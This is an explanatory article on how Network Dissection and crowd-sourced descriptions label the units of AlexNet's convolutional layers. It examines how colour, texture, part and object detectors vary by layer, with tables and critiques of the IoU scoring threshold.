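# How the concepts detected by convolutional networks change from layer to layer

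## Convolutional networks and how dissection labels their units

In the early layers of a convolutional neural network trained to classify photographs, most units that match a nameable visual concept match a colour or a texture. In the last layers, most of these units match an object, such as a car or grass, and fewer match a part of an object or a whole scene.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported this pattern (the layer order) in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added counts by layer and type of concept. The finding is fairly easy to misread because "unit" and "match" both have technical meanings here.

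### Filters, units and activation maps

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. A convolutional network turns that grid into a class name, such as "beagle" or "kitchen", by passing it through a stack of layers. The main operation in the stack is convolution, which uses filters. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter is 11 pixels wide and 11 pixels high and has a weight for each colour at each position, which makes 363 weights.

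The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until the filter has crossed the whole image.

A filter's weights determine which patches give a high total. If the weights are negative in the left half and positive in the right half, the two halves cancel on a blank wall, but the total is large on a border with a dark left side and a bright right side. A filter with positive weights for red and negative weights for green and blue has its highest totals on red patches, whatever their shape.

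The totals from one filter form a grid called the activation map. On an image 227 pixels wide, an 11-pixel filter that moves in steps of four has (227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55 positions from left to right, so the map holds 55 × 55 = 3,025 values. A unit is one channel of a layer, meaning a single filter and the map it produces. AlexNet's first layer has 96 units, so it produces 96 maps. Many authors instead count every position in every map as a separate neuron. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), who built AlexNet, counted 500,000 neurons this way in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units.

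The second layer applies filters to the first layer's maps, as the first layer does to the colour channels. Each second-layer filter covers a 5 × 5 window across a stack of maps, so a second-layer unit computes a weighted sum of first-layer responses. The third layer takes its input from the second, and so on. Depth is the number of layers that an image has passed through.

AlexNet also applies max-pooling after the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. Max-pooling slides a 3 × 3 window across each map in steps of two positions and keeps only the largest value in each window, which roughly halves the map's width. Pooling preserves strong responses but makes their positions less exact. The fully connected layers come after the fifth convolutional layer and combine its outputs to predict the image's class. Their units produce a single value per image instead of a map. Dissection needs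 a map, so it stops at the fifth convolutional layer.

The weights start out random and are adjusted during training. A program compares the network's answer for each image with the correct class and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. No step in this procedure refers to wheels or stripes, and Bau and colleagues stress that nothing forces the network to split its task into parts that a person could interpret. A unit that ends up matching "wheel" does so as a by-product of learning to classify.

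### The receptive field

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its response at one position. For a first-layer unit, this is the 11 × 11 patch under the filter. Later units have larger receptive fields because they combine neighbouring values from the layer before. For example, if filters are three pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, a value in the second layer depends on three neighbouring values in the first, each of which depends on three pixels. These three patches overlap, so together they span five pixels. If the first filter moves two pixels at a time instead, the patches are further apart and span seven.

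Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the general rule. For a plain stack of layers, with window width *k* and step *s* at each layer, the width of the receptive field is

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the layers up to the one in question and pooling counts as a layer. Every layer adds its window width less one, multiplied by all the steps before it. In AlexNet the first convolution gives 11 pixels. Pooling adds 2 × 4 = 8 and brings the width to 19. The second convolution adds 4 × 8 = 32, for 51, and the second pooling adds 2 × 8 = 16, for 67. By then neighbouring positions in a map lie 16 pixels apart in the image, so each of the last three convolutions adds 32 pixels even though its own window is only three positions wide.

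| Layer | Units | Filter window | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 |

At one position, a conv1 unit receives input from about a quarter of one percent of the image, and a conv5 unit from slightly more than half. The conv1 unit's 11-pixel square can contain an edge or a patch of colour, but hardly a recognisable dog. These widths are upper limits. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured much smaller regions in the later layers of trained networks.

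### ImageNet and Places

Most of the evidence on AlexNet comes from two copies with the same layers but different training images. One was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, nearly all of which are kinds of object. The other was trained on Places, whose classes are kinds of scene, such as kitchen, living room and coast. Places has two versions, Places205 with 2.4 million images in 205 classes and Places365 with 1.6 million in 365.

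Zhou, Khosla and colleagues report that the ImageNet copy's first guess was right for 57.4% of test images and the Places205 copy's for 50.0%. Because the two tasks differ, these percentages are weak evidence of which copy is better. Comparing the copies is still useful because the Places205 copy was trained only on scene labels, never on object labels, so a unit in it that matches "lamp" cannot have learned to do so from a lamp label.

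### From a unit to a label

Before dissection, researchers found out what a unit responds to by looking at images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked them to name the common theme. This works for AlexNet, but Zhou and colleagues note that it does not scale to much larger networks. Network Dissection replaces the workers' judgement with a fixed vocabulary and a score.

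The vocabulary of concepts comes from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. People had already marked the objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes in these collections. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images.

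| Concept type | Number of concepts | Example | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | pink | 59,250 |
| Texture | 47 | swirly | 140 |
| Material | 32 | metal | 1,703 |
| Part | 234 | headboard | 854 |
| Object | 584 | flower | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | street | 38 |

The six counts add up to 1,376, whereas the authors give a total of 1,197 concepts. Probably some words appear under more than one type. (That AlexNet also has 1,376 convolutional units is a coincidence.)

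Dissection leaves the trained network unchanged. A program runs every Broden image through the network once and stores the activation map of every unit.

It then sets a separate threshold for each unit, because the typical size of the responses differs from unit to unit. The threshold is the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions across all the images. For a conv5 unit, which has 169 positions per image, this is less than one position per image on average. The strong responses need not be spread evenly across images. A unit could exceed its threshold at 40 positions in one photograph of a dog and at none in the next 46 photographs, and still have an overall rate of about 0.5%.

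A 13 × 13 map is far coarser than the label mask, so the program enlarges it to the label mask's resolution. It places each original value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the values between them by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest original values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, a black-and-white image of where the unit is most active.

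Now the program can compare the mask with the labels. For a unit *k* and a concept *c*, let M be the unit's mask in an image and L the set of pixels with that label. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels that lie in at least one. Both sums run over many images before the division, so a single well-matched image cannot give a unit a high score. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's type. For example, a close-up of woven cloth from the texture collection has no object labels, so it does not lower a unit's score for "dog".

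Comparing AlexNet's 1,376 units with 1,197 concepts gives about 1.6 million such scores. Each unit's label is its highest-scoring concept. If a unit overlaps with both "car" and "road", only the one with the higher score counts. If that score is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept. Otherwise, it counts as unlabeled, although it may well respond to something that Broden has no label for.

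### How much overlap 0.04 is

Suppose a set of images has 10 million pixels, 100,000 of which are labeled "dog". A unit's mask covers the 50,000 pixels where it is most active, or 0.5% of the total, and 6,000 of those are dog pixels. The union is 100,000 + 50,000 − 6,000 = 144,000 pixels, so the IoU is 6,000 / 144,000, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a dog detector, even though 88% of its mask contains no dog and the mask misses 94% of the dog pixels.

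The overlap is still well above chance. A mask of the same size scattered at random over these images would cover about 500 dog pixels and score 0.003. A score of 0.04 therefore shows a real but loose statistical association between unit and concept, and the word "detector" overstates it, at least at the lower end of the scale.

Real scores are higher than 0.04, though not by as much as one might expect. On the method's project page, Bau and colleagues show selected units from three larger networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. To score 0.293, the unit in the invented example would need 34,000 pixels on dogs, about two thirds of its mask and a third of all the dog pixels. In the results that their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, put online for AlexNet's first layer, unit 66 has the label "red" with a score of 0.11, and unit 58 has the label "sky", an object in Broden's scheme, with a score of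 0.06. MIT CSAIL also lists a car unit in the last layer of a Places-trained AlexNet, with a score of 0.19.

Six units in that same listing have the label "tree". They count as six detectors but only one unique detector, because the number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer matches. Bau and colleagues use the number of unique detectors to measure how interpretable a layer is. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, found 49 object detectors for 21 different objects in the last convolutional layer of the ImageNet AlexNet, where dog was the most frequent label, and 81 for 40 objects in the Places version. Whether objects prevail in a layer can therefore depend on whether units or concepts are counted, because many duplicate dog units increase the share of objects only when units are counted.

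## The layer-by-layer counts in AlexNet

The earliest layer-by-layer counts for AlexNet come from a 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in which online workers described the network's units. The workers' answers roughly show the order in which concepts appear across the layers. Later dissection papers used descriptions from this study to decide which units count as interpretable.

### What the crowd workers reported

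The study covered the ImageNet and Places205 copies at five layers: pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5. A pool layer holds the preceding convolution's maps after max-pooling, so pool1 has the same 96 units as conv1, and pool5 has the same 256 as conv5.

Each of a unit's 60 top images had the active region marked out. Besides typing the common theme in any words, a worker marked the images that did not fit it and placed the theme in one of six groups:

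- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or a leg
- objects, such as a car or a person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor

Workers chose their own wording because a fixed list of terms might have biased their answers or hidden interesting themes. To catch careless work, the form included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit and accepted an answer only if the worker marked all three as misfits.

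A unit's precision is the percentage of its images that fit the theme. In the last layer of the Places copy, a unit for "legs" reached 96%, one for "lamps" 84% and one for "shrubs" only 54%. The published distribution includes only units above 75%, so at least 46 of the 60 images had to fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. The test covers only a unit's strongest responses, so a unit could pass for "legs" while not responding to most of the legs in the image collection, or while responding moderately to many things that are not legs.

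In both copies, simple elements and colours are more common at pool1 and pool2, and objects and scenes at conv4 and pool5. In MIT News' *Object recognition for free*, Antonio Torralba, a co-author, estimated that in the Places copy more than half of the first-layer units are tuned to lines or simple colours, and about half of the top-layer units to particular objects. He was less sure about the other top-layer units, which might detect objects badly, respond to pieces that have no name, or be incompletely trained.

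The two copies differ in the later layers. The Places copy has more object and scene units, although it was trained without object labels. The ImageNet copy has more units for simple elements and colours, and more for object parts, with a peak around conv4. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues point out that objects are the parts of a scene, so bed and desk units are useful to a network that has to tell bedrooms from offices. By the same reasoning, head and leg units might be useful to a network that has to tell one animal from another, which would fit the larger number of part units in the ImageNet copy.

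A separate test in the same study did not depend on anyone's descriptions. The researchers ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through both copies and picked the 100 with the highest average activation at each layer of each copy. At pool2, the number of ImageNet pictures among the 100 was nearly the same, with 55 for the ImageNet copy and 47 for the Places copy. The copies differed clearly from conv4 onwards, and at fc7, the second fully connected layer, the counts were 78 and 24.

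The paper also reports that 115 of the 256 pool5 units in the Places copy do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. That figure is hard to compare with the six groups because it uses a different definition of "object". For this count, the workers' phrases were translated into the categories of another image collection, in which grass and road are objects. In the workers' scheme, they are the standard examples of regions and surfaces.

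### The dissection counts

Zhou, Bau and colleagues published the counts by layer and concept type that people usually have in mind when they cite the layer order. They first used human judgments, without any IoU score, to choose the interpretable units. Three raters looked at each unit's top image patches, and each wrote a short phrase for the unit and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase if the raters agreed and the one with the highest confidence score if they did not. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and the unit counted as interpretable if they accepted it.

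The table gives the number of units of each type, with its share of the layer's interpretable units in brackets.

| Concept type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 (63%) | 45 (36%) | 44 (18%) | 19 (7%) | 12 (6%) |
| Texture | 19 (33%) | 53 (42%) | 64 (26%) | 72 (28%) | 23 (12%) |
| Material | 0 | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (3%) | 8 (4%) |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 (5%) | 17 (7%) | 16 (8%) |
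| Object | 2 (4%) | 22 (17%) | 109 (44%) | 127 (49%) | 114 (59%) |
| Scene | 0 | 4 (3%) | 15 (6%) | 14 (5%) | 21 (11%) |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Units left out | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

Colour detectors fall from 36 of 57 interpretable units at conv1 to 12 of 194 at conv5, while object detectors rise from 2 of 57 to 114 of 194. But the table leaves out 494 of the network's 1,376 units (36%), including slightly more than half of those at conv2, because no phrase for them passed the raters' check.

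### Which network, and whose labels

The counts describe only the copy of AlexNet trained on Places205. This is easy to miss in the journal paper, because the text around the table mentions both copies. But Bau and colleagues had published the same row of interpretable units, from 57 of 96 to 194 of 256, in their conference paper, where they say that the raters judged AlexNet trained on Places205. Neither paper has a matching table for the ImageNet copy, so these counts cannot confirm or refute the peak in part units that the crowd workers found in that copy.

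Zhou, Bau and colleagues do not say how the types were assigned. A person could have sorted the raters' phrases into types, or each unit could have been given the type of its automatic label. The table uses Broden's six types, not the groups that the workers chose from in 2014, which put materials and textures together and had a separate group for regions and surfaces.

Automatic labels seem more likely. The two object units at conv1 are a small clue, since dissection can give even a first-layer unit the object label "sky" if it responds to plain blue. Bau and colleagues show a case from the ImageNet copy, a conv1 unit that people described as "blue" and that dissection labelled "sky". (A person might also write "sky" for a blue patch, so the clue is weak.)

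If the labels are automatic, the table probably ignores the usual threshold of 0.04. The six counts in each column add up exactly to the number of interpretable units, so every such unit has a type, however low its best score. There are also too many object units for that threshold. Zhou, Bau and colleagues count 81 object detectors above it among the 256 conv5 units of the Places365 copy, in their workshop slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*. The table has 114 object units for the Places205 copy, which Bau and colleagues rank as less interpretable on the project page. An "object unit" in the table therefore probably meets a weaker standard than an object detector.

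Raters accepted the automatic label for 37% of the interpretable units at conv1, compared with 71% at conv5. If the types are based on these labels, the table is less reliable for the early layers than for the later ones.

### "Dominate" and "emerge"

Bau and colleagues summarise the layer order by saying that colour and texture concepts "dominate" at conv1 and conv2, while more object and part detectors "emerge" in conv5. Both verbs fit the general trend, but each verb combines several claims, and the counts support some of them better than others.

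Together, colour and texture dominate the first two layers, making up 55 of the 57 interpretable units at conv1 and 98 of the 126 at conv2. Colour units outnumber texture units by almost two to one at conv1, but texture units are more numerous at conv2. The number of colour units peaks at 45 in conv2 and is 44 in conv3, while the number of texture units keeps increasing until it peaks at 72 in conv4.

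Conv2 already has 22 object units, so "emerge" is the more misleading word, because it suggests that they first appear near the end. At conv3, the middle layer, objects are already the largest group, with 109 units. Texture has 64, and colour and texture together have 108. Conv5 has fewer object units than conv4.

The part counts also don't follow the textbook sequence of edges, textures, parts and then objects. Part units first appear at conv3, after the first object units, and they don't predominate at any layer. Their number peaks at 17 in conv4 and is 16 in conv5, but a difference of one unit in a single trained network is not meaningful.

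Zhou, Bau and colleagues worded the later paper more carefully, saying that part, object and scene detectors are "more frequent at conv4 and conv5". This is correct for their combined share of interpretable units, which rises from 55% at conv3 to 61% at conv4 and 78% at conv5.

The change also seems to happen in stages. The share of colour units falls most steeply between conv1 and conv2, from 63% to 36%, while the share of object units rises most steeply one layer later, from 17% to 44%. Texture accounts for more than a quarter of the interpretable units at conv4 and then drops to 12%. None of the types disappears, and conv5 still has 35 colour and texture units.

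### Units, shares and unique detectors

Some of these statements depend on whether units are compared by number or by share. AlexNet's layers range from 96 units at conv1 to 384 at conv3 and conv4, so a type can gain units simply because the layer is wider. From conv4 to conv5, the width falls from 384 to 256 and the number of object units falls from 127 to 114, but their share of interpretable units rises from 49% to 59%.

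The shares given so far are shares of the interpretable units, while the next table gives shares of all the units in the layer.

| Share of all units | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Texture | 20% | 21% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Object | 2% | 9% | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| Material, part or scene | 0% | 2% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Left out | 41% | 51% | 36% | 33% | 24% |

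Texture is the clearest example of the difference. Between conv1 and conv4, the number of texture units almost quadruples, from 19 to 72. Their share of interpretable units falls from 33% to 28%, and their share of all units barely changes, from 20% to 19%. The same counts can therefore support the claim that texture units become more common, less common or stay about as common over the first four layers.

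On this second measure, objects are the largest named group at conv5 but not a majority. At conv2, the largest group is the units that nobody could describe to the raters' satisfaction.

The left-out units may well respond to something, but if the types in the table are right, they could not change whether object units outnumber colour and texture units at conv1 or conv5. If all 39 left-out units at conv1 were object units, there would be 41 object units, still fewer than the 55 colour and texture units. If all 62 left-out units at conv5 were colour or texture units, there would be 97 colour and texture units, still fewer than the 114 object units.

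The middle layers fail this test. The table leaves out 137 units at conv3, and if half of them were texture units, texture units would outnumber object units by 133 (64 + 69) to 109. There is no particular reason to think they are, but the claim that objects already lead at conv3 applies only to interpretable units and is less certain than the contrast between the first and last layers.

The number of unique detectors, by contrast, depends heavily on the vocabulary. Broden has only 11 colours, so the 36 colour units at conv1 can match at most 11 different concepts, whereas the 19 texture units could match up to 19. By this count, texture might lead at conv1 even though colour has nearly twice as many units. At conv2, the 22 object units could also match more concepts than the 45 colour units do.

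This is a problem for readers because Bau and colleagues illustrate the layer order with a chart of unique detectors, while the later table counts units, and the two can differ. On the project page, Bau and colleagues say the conv5 units of the Places copy represent many objects and textures, some scenes, parts and materials, "and a color". The table lists 12 colour units for that layer. Both can be correct if the 12 units share one colour, or if most of them score below 0.04.

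Counting units rather than concepts can change which training set ranks higher. In AlexNet's last layer, the copy trained on Places has more object detectors and detects more distinct objects than the copy trained on ImageNet. In ResNet, a much deeper network, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found more object detectors after training on ImageNet (858 against 774) but more distinct objects after training on Places (84 against 75).

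The share of interpretable units is probably the best single measure of how the mix of concepts changes with depth, because neither the width of a layer nor the number of words in Broden for each type of concept directly limits it. The share of all units is a useful check on it. The number of unique detectors is a better measure of how wide a range of concepts a layer covers.

### Free descriptions without Broden

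The human descriptions collected for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) offer a check that uses neither Broden nor the six groups of 2014. Crowd workers looked at the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and summarized in one sentence what the regions showed. Three people described each unit. The paper then calculates the percentages of words in each layer's descriptions that were adjectives and nouns.

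| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 copy, adjectives | 26.8% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Places365 copy, nouns | 38.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet copy, adjectives | 24.3% | 19.4% | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet copy, nouns | 37.5% | 37.8% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 46.0% |

In both copies of AlexNet, adjectives become rarer with depth and nouns become more common, as expected if people describe early units by how things look and late units by what things are. The change is much gentler than in the dissection counts. In the Places copy, the share of adjectives hardly changes before conv4, whereas colour loses most of its share by conv3 in the dissection table.

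Counting parts of speech is an imprecise way to classify concepts. One worker described a conv2 unit as "red objects", which adds a noun to the count although the theme is a colour. The same texture can count as a noun ("stripes") or an adjective ("striped"). Such descriptions probably make the layers look more alike than they are.

The descriptions can also be roughly compared with the unique detectors, and they are not limited to 11 colours. In the Places365 copy, workers used 297 different words for the conv2 units and 486 for the conv5 units, even though the conv5 descriptions were slightly shorter on average. Both layers have 256 units, so layer width does not explain the difference.

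## How the labels and the score shape the result

Network Dissection uses the same images, words and scoring rule at every layer. A bias that affects all layers equally can make colour units look rarer than they are, but only a bias that affects some layers more than others can distort the comparison between layers such as conv1 and conv5. This could happen if the units in some layers respond to things that Broden has no words for.

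### Edges, lines and curves

Broden has no label for an edge, a single line, a curve or a corner. Its nearest labels are textures such as "striped" and "chequered", which describe a pattern that fills a whole photograph. A unit that responds to one slanted edge therefore either scores low on every label or gets the label of something that happens to contain slanted edges.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden's colours and textures are good matches for only a minority of units at the lowest layer. Broden also lacks labels for what some late units detect. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is narrower than any concept in Broden. The effect on the layer order depends on whether more units lack a good label in the early layers than in the late ones.

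*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggests that many early units do. It sorts the 1,056 units in the first five layers of another, deeper ImageNet classifier, InceptionV1, into families, based on the images that activate each unit, synthetic images made to activate it, and its connections to adjacent layers. Most first-layer units respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle, and the paper reports the same two kinds in the first layer of every vision model its authors had examined. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond most strongly to a single long line, and small curve and corner detectors appear alongside colour and texture units. The fourth layer adds larger curves, small circles and triangles, and the fifth adds spirals and the boundaries between objects.

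Olah and colleagues also looked at the dissection labels for the fifth of these layers. Many units that seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. One unit best matched "cat", although it seems to respond to whiskers that point left. Labels like this raise the number of units counted as object detectors in the middle of a network. But the catalogue by Olah and colleagues is a matter of judgement. They call some of its families categories of convenience, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

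The closest evidence for AlexNet itself comes from *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018), which tested the ImageNet copy with 362 white silhouettes on a black background. These were 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, which earlier studies had used to test cells in V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex. For each unit, the researchers fitted a model of how sharply it prefers an outline to curve and where on the outline it prefers the curve to lie. One conv2 unit prefers a sharp point at the upper left, and the model's predictions have a correlation of almost 0.8 with its responses. In an untrained network, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, so much of this tuning comes from training. The test provides little evidence about conv1, because the shapes were 32 pixels wide and mostly overfilled its 11-pixel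 receptive fields.

Pospisil and colleagues then checked which photographs activate the ten best-fitting units in each layer. In conv2, lines and surface textures, such as the pattern of a bedspread, worked as well as object outlines. From conv3 to conv5, more of the units responded to a section of an object's border, such as the underside of a dog's paw, or to a whole circle. In the later layers, the units' preferences also depended less on a shape's exact position. Shape tuning therefore changes with depth in AlexNet, but Broden has no concept type for it. Ten selected units per layer cannot show how common such tuning is.

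A third study, *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018), found texture units and shape units in the same layers of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. For each unit, the researchers generated a set of images that all activated it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. One unit in the third block of layers responds to a dark grid on a lighter background, wherever the grid lines fall and whatever their angle. Another responds only to a circular form in the lower half of its receptive field, but the form's size and colour can vary. Cadena and colleagues call the grid unit a texture detector and the circle unit a shape detector, and they treat these as two ends of a spectrum.

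Broden has labels that fit the grid unit but none for the circle unit. A shape detector can also look like a texture detector. When Cadena and colleagues generated a larger image to activate a shape-selective unit at as many positions as possible, the result looked like a field of slanted edges, without the circular pattern the unit prefers. A photograph full of slanted lines could probably activate such a unit at many positions and lead Network Dissection to label it a texture detector. How often this happens may depend on the network, since the same tests found hardly any texture detectors in the early layers of ResNet-50.

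Zhou and colleagues give two examples of automatic labels that disagree with people's descriptions, both from an AlexNet trained on Places. One conv4 unit has the automatic label "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". Another has the label "chequered", while people called it "windows". Both descriptions can fit the same image patches, since a crosswalk is a set of parallel stripes, but the choice determines whether the unit counts as detecting a simple pattern or a physical thing. These two errors go in opposite directions, so they would roughly cancel out in the counts.

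### How often people accepted the labels

The raters' judgements give a better idea of how common such errors are. For each interpretable unit in the Places copy, raters saw a word or phrase alongside 15 images with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether it described most of the patches. Automatic labels and human phrases came in random order, and the raters did not know which were which. The table gives the percentage of automatic labels they accepted, followed by the percentage of human phrases.

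| Automatic / human | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 44 / 92 | 53 / 80 | 55 / 82 | 42 / 84 | 67 / 100 |
| Texture | 26 / 68 | 58 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 54 / 81 | 39 / 96 |
| Material | – | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 89 / 78 | 75 / 100 |
| Part | – | – | 85 / 92 | 71 / 94 | 75 / 88 |
| Object | 0 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 57 / 84 | 65 / 83 | 75 / 90 |
| Scene | – | 50 / 25 | 53 / 67 | 29 / 71 | 86 / 81 |
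| All types | 37 / 82 | 56 / 76 | 54 / 83 | 59 / 82 | 71 / 91 |

Some of these percentages are based on very few units. For example, conv1 has only two object units, and conv2 has only four scene units.

At conv1, raters accepted the human phrases more often than the automatic labels by 45 percentage points, compared with 20 to 29 points in the other layers. The human phrases had an advantage because a unit counted as interpretable only if raters had already accepted its phrase once, but this was true at every layer and so does not explain the larger gap at conv1. People could usually find an acceptable phrase for these conv1 units, so difficulty in describing early units does not fully explain the low figure for the automatic labels. The most likely reason is that Broden lacks the necessary words.

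Texture labels are unreliable in the last layer as well. Raters accepted 39% of them at conv5, compared with 96% of the human phrases for the same units.

Multiplying these percentages by the unit counts gives the number of units of each type whose labels people accepted. The published percentages are rounded, so the object counts at conv4 and conv5 could be off by one.

| Units with an accepted label | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
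|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16 | 24 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Texture | 5 | 31 | 27 | 39 | 9 |
| Object | 0 | 13 | 62 | 82 | 85 |
| Material, part or scene | 0 | 3 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 21 | 71 | 133 | 153 | 138 |
| Interpretable units with a rejected label | 36 | 55 | 114 | 105 | 56 |

The layer order stays the same under this stricter count and becomes slightly clearer. Colour and texture make up all of the accepted labels at conv1 and 12% at conv5, while objects go from none to 62%. With the rejected labels included, colour and texture make up 18% at conv5 and objects 59%. Wrong labels therefore did not create the contrast between the first and last layers.

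The rejected labels cast doubt on the claim that colour dominates conv1. Raters accepted a colour label for only 16 of the layer's 96 units. If even half of the 36 units with rejected labels respond to edges or lines, that half outnumbers those 16. At conv3, in the middle of the network, objects still lead, with 62 accepted labels against 51 for colour and texture combined, but raters rejected the labels of 114 other units.

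This kind of check can miss labels that are too broad, because raters see only the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that it measures only how many of those images fit the label. If a unit responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals, the label "animal" is too broad, but it fits every strongly activating image as well as "pet" does. A broad colour word such as "brown" should have the same advantage with raters, yet they still rejected more than half of the colour labels at conv1.

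### The highest score a colour can reach

The scoring rule treats common and rare concepts differently. Let *a* be the share of pixels where a unit is active, *f* the share that a concept covers, and *x* the share where the two overlap. Then

IoU = x / (a + f − x)

The score rises as the overlap grows, but the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions. In the best case the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. The overlap is then min(a, f), the union is max(a, f), and so

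IoU ≤ min(a, f) / max(a, f)

A score of 1 is possible only if the mask and the concept are the same size. Dissection sets each unit's activation threshold so that its mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels. A concept that covers more than 0.5% / 0.04 = 12.5% of the pixels therefore can't reach a score of 0.04, even if every pixel of the mask lies on it. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%, and can score at most 0.055.

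| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Part of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% (average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

A unit counts as a detector for a colour of average frequency only if about 74% of its mask is on that colour. For an object that covers 1% of the pixels, 12% is enough. A random mask would have 9% of its pixels on the colour and 1% on the object. These figures are approximate because enlarging the activation map changes the size of the mask somewhat.

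The conv1 unit that MIT CSAIL lists as "red" scores 0.11, twice the ceiling for an average colour. The formula allows this if red covers no more than 0.005 / 0.11 = 4.5% of the pixels, which is plausible because photographs probably contain much more grey, brown and black than red. The score is only a weak test of the ceiling, and scores for grey or brown would be more informative.

The ceiling also limits a common criticism of the method. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the 0.04 cutoff "surprisingly low", criticises Bau and colleagues for not explaining it, and notes that even the best units they show reach only about 0.3. The criticism is fair for the object labels, because the cutoff is lenient for most objects and a unit can pass with most of its mask on other things. For an average colour, though, 0.04 is almost three quarters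 of the highest possible score, which makes the cutoff strict for common colours.

IoU does usually give a lower score when a label is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, and in another they added labels to random images until the concept was twice as common. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Most of the measures failed at least one test, but IoU passed both, with a lower score for 94% of units in the first test and almost all units in the second.

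Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. In the theoretical version, the unit is active exactly where the concept is present, so *a* equals *f* and the ceiling is 1. Network Dissection instead gives every unit a mask of about the same size, however common its concept is. In a further comparison on units with known concepts, mostly in the final layer, correlation identified the right concept more reliably than IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because no single activation threshold works well for all units, and correlation does not need one.

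### How a colour unit can get an object label

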